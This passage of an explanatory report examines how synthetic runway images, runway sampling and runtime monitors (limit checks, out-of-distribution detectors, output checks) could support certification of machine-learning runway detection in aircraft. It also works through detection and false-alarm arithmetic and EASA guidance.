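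To test how much the image source matters, the team trained eleven detectors: one on each of the five sources, one on each combination of four, and one on all five. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. The detector trained only on X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all the others. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, worked reasonably well on each other's images but less well on images with three-dimensional scenery.

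Training the detector on four of the five sources is a useful way to approximate real flight, because the fifth source is new to the detector, as real conditions would be. The detectors trained this way mostly scored close to the one trained on all five. But all five sources might omit the same condition, such as reflections from standing water, and then the similar scores would be weak evidence that the detector works in real flight.

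Neither LARD paper measures how much worse a detector trained on synthetic images does on real ones. Ducoffe and colleagues set this as a task and supplied 103 hand-labelled real images of 38 runways, but reported no results. Other researchers have since reported separate scores on the synthetic and real images, but so few real images can give only a rough answer. If a detector found the runway in 90 per cent of the real images, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, even if the images were independent.

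Daedalean's validation results partly measure the gap between performance on real and synthetic images. The median error was 1.6 pixels on held-back real images and 0.8 on synthetic ones, and the 95th percentile error was more than twice as high on the real images. Some of the difference may come from errors in the human labels on the real images, since the synthetic labels are exact. The network had also trained on many real images, and one trained only on synthetic images would probably have a larger gap.

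### What would let synthetic images count towards coverage

A good test of simulated images is whether a model fails on the same approaches in simulation as in reality. Realistic looks are not enough, because a network may rely on different features than a person does. LARD 2.0's tools make this test fairly easy, since they accept aircraft positions from other sources, including recorded flights. Engineers could film a real approach, recreate it with the same positions, time and weather, and compare the model's errors on the two sets of images.

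The comparison should be made pair by pair. Suppose engineers recreate 200 approaches in rain, and the model misses the runway in 10 of the real ones and 10 of the synthetic ones. The error rates agree perfectly. If the misses were unrelated, however, chance alone would produce an average overlap of

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{200} = 0.5 \text{ approaches.}$$

If eight or nine of the failures occur on the same approaches, the simulator is probably reproducing whatever causes the model to fail. If only one does, the simulator matches the error rate but not the causes of the errors, and engineers should not rely on it for conditions they have never filmed.

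If such pairs give good results, synthetic images could reasonably count for conditions between the filmed ones. For example, real flights in light and heavy rain could support synthetic images of moderate rain, but not of snow. Engineers should also use runways that neither the model's developers nor the simulator's have worked with, so that nobody can tune the simulation to match them.

### Whether sampling can replace a list

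Engineers may not need to list every feature of the runways a function will serve if they can sample those runways at random. The sample will contain worn paint, nearby roads and rivers with bridges in roughly their true proportions, even if no one has listed them. If a model worked at 130 randomly chosen runways that were not used to develop it, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail at no more than about 2.3 per cent of the rest. Runway markings also follow international standards, so runways vary less than most things in camera images.

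A manufacturer could go further and avoid unseen runways. Daedalean's system already works only with runways in its onboard database. In Florida, the team recorded over 40 approaches in three two-hour flights, or about nine minutes of flying per approach. At that rate, recording 25 approaches to each of LARD 2.0's 980 runways would take about 3,700 flight hours. That is expensive for a small company, but an airline with cameras on its aircraft could collect more than that on its ordinary flights.

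The case against sampling is that a sample describes the runways only as they were when it was collected. Airports repaint markings, build roads and close taxiways, and snow can change a runway's appearance overnight. Even at Brno, where the training data included the runway, the network had a median error of 5.8 pixels on new approaches. A sample is also likely to miss rare combinations of conditions. Regulators generally expect a major failure, the kind that level C covers, to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A bound of 2.3 per cent is far too high to meet that expectation, so other parts of the aircraft, or the pilot, would have to catch most of the model's errors.

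Sampling seems a good way to find operating conditions that belong on the list, but weak evidence that the list is complete. Belkacem and colleagues take a similar position when they call the ODD and the trained model the two pillars of data assessment. The ODD guides data collection before training, and the trained model's behaviour then shows which data to add.

An experiment could show how far this process can go. Engineers would randomly select several hundred of the runways the function is meant to serve, film approaches to them over a full year, and set half of the runways aside. They would train the same model on 25, 50, 100 and 200 of the remaining runways and test each version on the runways set aside. Independent reviewers would then assign each failure a cause, such as glare or a parallel road, using rules fixed in advance.

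The total number of failures would matter less than how many had a cause that appeared only once. By a standard statistical estimate, known as Good–Turing, the probability that the next failure will have a new cause is about

$$\frac{\text{causes seen exactly once}}{\text{all failures}}.$$

If 3 of 100 failures had causes that appeared only once, about 3 per cent of future failures would have new causes, and engineers could add the known causes to the envelope with some confidence. If 40 of the 100 had such causes, and this share stayed high as the number of training runways grew, sampling would not be enough. The manufacturer should then limit the function to runways where the manufacturer had recent recordings of its own, and to approaches that the pilot could complete without the function.

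## Whether a mismatch can be detected in flight

A runway function can encounter conditions that nobody listed, even at airports its manufacturer has filmed recently. A regulator can accept more of this risk at approval if the aircraft can detect a mismatch in time for something else to take over. All three views on the envelope rely on such detection to some extent. Engineers who start from the intended operation can check each flight against the written ranges, and those who start from recordings can check it with the kernel affinity score of Christensen and colleagues. Engineers who settle mismatches layer by layer need a monitor to trigger the constituent's switch to its fallback.

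Runtime monitors can check whether listed parameters are within their limits, whether an input resembles the training data, and whether the model's output is credible. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for each of these three checks on the same runway detector, so the results are directly comparable.

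### Checking listed parameters

A limit check rejects an input if any measured parameter is outside its range in the envelope. It catches outliers such as a take-off at Mach 0.45, and engineers can verify it like ordinary software because it is a simple rule.

Engineers can also generate the check directly from the envelope. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues enter the range of each parameter into a tool, which exports the ranges as text. A converter then turns each limit into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. This reduces the risk that someone copies a limit wrongly, or updates the envelope but not the monitor. The team applied the method to logs from drone flights and simulated flights.

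Some conditions are easy to write down but hard to measure. The DLR paper gives road surface as an example, because a sensor may be unable to tell cobblestones from concrete. Daedalean's requirement for a "fairly maintained" runway has the same problem. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes training a monitor to predict, from signals the system can measure, whether the system is about to leave its ODD. But the monitor is also a learned model, so it needs its own envelope.

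*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests that measured how much a limit check helps. A drone stood in for an air taxi and used a neural network to detect people on the landing site. The envelope allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. In October 2022, the team made twelve flights over an airfield, mostly with mannequins on the ground. Some flights were well outside the envelope, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

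The team labelled 587 of the 6,993 images. Across all the labelled images, 74 per cent of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51 per cent of the mannequins. For those inside the envelope, the figures rose to 96 and 87 per cent.

Rejecting images from outside the envelope clearly helped. But 80 metres is so far beyond the 50-metre limit that the result does not show whether the limit is set correctly. Flights at 45 and 55 metres would have been more informative. The network also missed 13 per cent of the mannequins inside the envelope, in daylight and good weather, and a limit check cannot catch those misses.

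The check can also miss a mismatch because of what it measures. This one inferred the camera's angle from the aircraft's attitude, so if a mechanic refitted the camera at a slant and nobody updated the monitor, it would show a normal angle whenever the aircraft was level.

DLR is currently working on tests closer to the limits. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a system that uses a model of the ODD to generate simulated flights inside the envelope and at its edges. The simulator can add rain, snow, fog and changes in daylight, and a monitor checks each run against the ODD. The engineers hope to use the results to refine the limits, but the project is unfinished and the paper reports none.

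Dario and colleagues found that a limit check helped much less with runway detection. They trained a small detector on synthetic LARD images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that matched the labelled box too loosely. Their limit check used LARD's ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, and rejected 20.5 per cent of the test images. The detector was right on 78 per cent of the rejected images and 80 per cent of the accepted ones. The same limits were more useful for checking the training data. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 available images were inside them, and the team removed the rest before training.

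### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An image can be unlike anything in the training data even if the aircraft's height, speed and attitude are normal. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in their review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, that a model usually covers only part of its ODD because some data are hard to collect. An input can therefore be inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the model.

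In the drone project, the detector reduces each image to four numbers: its brightness, its saturation, its entropy (here a stand-in for contrast) and the proportion of edges in it. Engineers fit a curve to each number's values in the training images and set a cut-off where there are too few images to trust the network. For unusual combinations, they use the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

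where $x$ contains the image's numbers, $\mu$ contains their averages in training, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. Suppose two of the numbers have a correlation of 0.9. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.5. If it is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is unusual alone.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The taped images all scored 0.01 or less for edges, while the lowest score without tape was 0.1. The other three scores hardly changed. The edge score separated the taped images cleanly, but the test covered only one deliberate fault, of a kind that the edge score measures well.

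Dario and colleagues tested a detector based on the same four numbers with five kinds of image damage, each at three strengths. These are some of the results:

| Test images | Images the model got wrong | Images the detector rejected | Wrong images it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Weak noise | 32% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 95% | 96% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |

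Frosted blur almost doubled the model's errors, but the detector rejected no more images than it did when they were undamaged. With weak noise, it rejected almost every image, although the model was still right on 68 per cent of the images. An image's unfamiliarity is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the model will get it wrong.

Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection algorithms in which performance fell when the training labels were unreliable. Many of the algorithms could not separate familiar inputs that the model had misclassified from unfamiliar inputs.

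### Checking the output

An output check looks for signs of model error, whatever the cause. It can reject a runway that changes shape abruptly between images, or a detection with low confidence. Dario and colleagues used a check on the network's internal values. After training, they grouped the values that accompanied correct detections and recorded the range of each group. In use, the check rejects detections whose values fall outside these ranges.

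The results for the undamaged images, recalculated as percentages, show how well each monitor separated right from wrong:

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Limit check | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal-value check | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

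Together, the monitors reduced undetected errors from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of all images, mostly because they rejected so many images (41 per cent). Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors, and the monitors caught 48 per cent. The internal-value check was the most selective, though it did much worse on damaged images. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

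Comparison with an independent sensor can provide stronger evidence. Torens and colleagues mention TaxiNet, a research system that steers an aircraft along the centreline while taxiing. Its monitor uses position and inertial sensors, as well as computer vision, to detect large deviations. If an unusual reflection misled the network, these sensors could reveal the deviation without anyone having anticipated reflections.

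Checking the network against another sensor works only if that sensor is accurate enough and available when the network fails. If a manufacturer fits a camera so that aircraft can land without satellite navigation, satellite navigation cannot be used to check the camera when the crew most needs the camera to be right.

### How far the novelty argument reaches

Kaakai and colleagues doubt that monitoring can detect novelty data, because engineers who knew what to look for would already have added the missing parameter to the envelope. They say the data would then be nominal, but under their own definitions the data would be outliers until the engineers extended the model to handle them.

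The argument is conclusive for limit checks, because novelty data are within every listed range. It is weaker for other monitors, because aircraft measure many things that an envelope may not mention. For example, airliners measure air temperature on every flight, and their radio altimeters measure height above the ground, the parameter that was missing when the aircraft took off from a runway at −200 feet. Engineers can feed such signals to a statistical detector without knowing which of them matter, but the detector may then raise too many false alarms. If it checked 50 independent signals and rejected an input whenever any signal was in its most extreme 1 per cent, it would reject about 39 per cent of ordinary inputs.

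An independent sensor may also reveal the effect of a missing parameter, as in the TaxiNet example. The warm take-off is harder to detect this way. At 14,000 feet, Mach 0.30 corresponds to about 189 knots in standard air and 201 knots in air 35 K warmer. A monitor could compare the speed from satellite navigation with the speed that the Mach number implies in standard air. The two would differ by 12 knots, but a 12-knot tailwind would produce the same difference, so a tolerance wide enough for ordinary winds would hide the problem. An engineer writing this comparison would have to choose an air temperature for the conversion, and would probably discover the missing parameter then.

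Inliers are easier to catch if a second source is available. Altitudes from an altimeter and from satellite navigation often differ by several hundred feet in normal operation, but reading 3,000 metres as 3,000 feet would create a difference of about 6,800 feet, which would stand out unless both values had passed through the same faulty conversion.

The following table shows what each monitor can be expected to catch, given how it works:

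| Input | Limit check | Unfamiliar-input detector | Output check or independent sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier: take-off at Mach 0.45 | Yes, if the aircraft measures the parameter | Usually, if training had no similar inputs | Only if the output is noticeably wrong |
| Novelty: take-off in warm air | No | Only if the missing parameter affects the signals it receives | Only if the effect exceeds the tolerance |
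| Inlier: metres read as feet | No | Only if the combination of values is unusual | Yes, if the second source does not share the error |
| Nominal input, wrong output | No | Rarely | Only if the error exceeds the tolerance |

A manufacturer can therefore leave some outliers to a limit check and a fallback, if both work. Novelty data are a greater risk when no other sensor can check the output in time. For example, if the function estimates the runway needed to stop, the crew learns the true distance only by abandoning the take-off. For such a function, engineers should investigate any suspected missing parameter before approval.

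### Missed detections and false alarms

Making a monitor more sensitive reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend specifying both rates as numbers instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

Suppose a fleet flies 100,000 hours a year and a mismatch occurs in one flight hour in 10,000. This frequency is an assumption chosen for illustration. The monitor detects 90 per cent of mismatches and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary hours:

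| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours with a mismatch | 9 | 1 |
| 99,990 hours without one | 1,000 | 98,990 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, so pilots might start to ignore the alarms. If the airline's crews abandoned a landing at every alarm, they would abandon about 1,000 landings a year unnecessarily. Engineers could reduce the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent by making the monitor less sensitive. But if it then detected only 60 per cent of mismatches, it would miss four a year across the fleet instead of one.

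How much mismatch a regulator can accept at approval depends on

$$\text{missed mismatches per hour} = \text{mismatches per hour} \times (1 - \text{detection rate}).$$

If every missed mismatch caused a major failure, regulators would accept at most about one missed mismatch in 100,000 flight hours. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of mismatches could meet this limit if one occurred every 10,000 hours. The three runway monitors together detected only 48 per cent of errors. If that rate applied to flight hours, mismatches would have to be rarer than one in 52,000 hours. This comparison is rough because the team measured the rate per image. The same rough conversion of their 39 per cent false-alarm rate would give the fleet about 39,000 false alarms a year.

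Camera monitors can also produce many alarms on a single flight. With 90 images in an approach and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per image, 60 per cent of approaches would have at least one false alarm if the images were independent. Designers could require several rejections in a row before an alarm, but that delays genuine warnings and does not help when glare lasts several seconds. In the drone project's design, Torens and colleagues give the pilot a warning light, the camera image and a count of rejected images over the last 30 seconds, and let them decide what to do.

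### Learning from service

Some mismatches are visible only across many flights. If high-elevation airports supply 2 per cent of the test data but 30 per cent of an airline's departures, no individual departure is abnormal, but the pattern soon appears in fleet records. If the airline's true share were 2 per cent, the chance of four or more high-elevation departures in its first 20 would be less than one in 1,000.

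Engineers have to record data in service and compare the as-operated envelope with the specified one to find such patterns. A log of rejected inputs would include cargo take-offs at Mach 0.45 but not take-offs in warm air, because the limit check accepts the warm-air inputs. The recorder should therefore also store accepted inputs, along with signals that are not part of the envelope, such as temperature and aircraft weight. Without those signals, engineers might see that the function sometimes fails but not what the failures have in common.

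Detecting a mismatch from service data is slow. If one flight in 200 takes off in unusually warm air and engineers need 30 such flights to recognise a pattern, the fleet must make about 6,000 flights, and crews will have had a wrong estimate on 30 of them. Service data also often lack the correct answer. Engineers can use an aircraft's recorded track to work out where the runway was in its camera images, but they rarely learn how much runway the aircraft would have needed to stop.

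The pilot has to respond to an alarm, but cannot correct the envelope. The airline has to supply the recordings, and the manufacturer has to analyse them to find out whether the new conditions were part of the functional intent. If they were, the manufacturer has to reopen the requirements, the data and the approval. Otherwise, the airline has to stop using the function in those conditions. Someone must also decide whether flights in those conditions can continue during the investigation. Hodge and colleagues recommend preparing, before deployment, an update strategy that sets out how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the cause.

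EASA's guidance already covers the equipment needed to detect a mismatch in flight. Torens and colleagues quote the relevant objectives from Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper*, all of which are addressed to the applicant. Under DA-02, requirements for the constituent must cover ODD and performance monitoring, detection of out-of-distribution inputs, and data recording. EXP-05 calls for monitoring inputs against their ranges and distribution, while EXP-06 and EXP-07 cover the output and its confidence. EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. Under EXP-19, users must receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act. These objectives do not by themselves set how large a difference between the recorded and specified envelopes should reopen an approval.

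The aircraft cannot correct a mismatch itself. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its proposed framework prevents continuous learning in safety-related systems. Agogino and colleagues instead describe engineers training a new model offline on service data and replacing the frozen one after a set period or number of operations.

The studies described here provide little field evidence. The drone flights took place over one airfield in one week, and the team had not connected the monitors to the autopilot. Dario and colleagues used stored synthetic images. Neither study followed an operating fleet, so they cannot show how often monitors would give false alarms in regular service or how many mismatches the recordings would reveal.

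Airlines could collect this evidence by running the function and its monitors in the background on ordinary flights, without showing the output to the crew. Engineers would analyse the recordings for mismatches that the monitors had missed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that these occur less than once in 100,000 hours, the trial would need about 300,000 flight hours with none found. A hundred airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a year to complete it.
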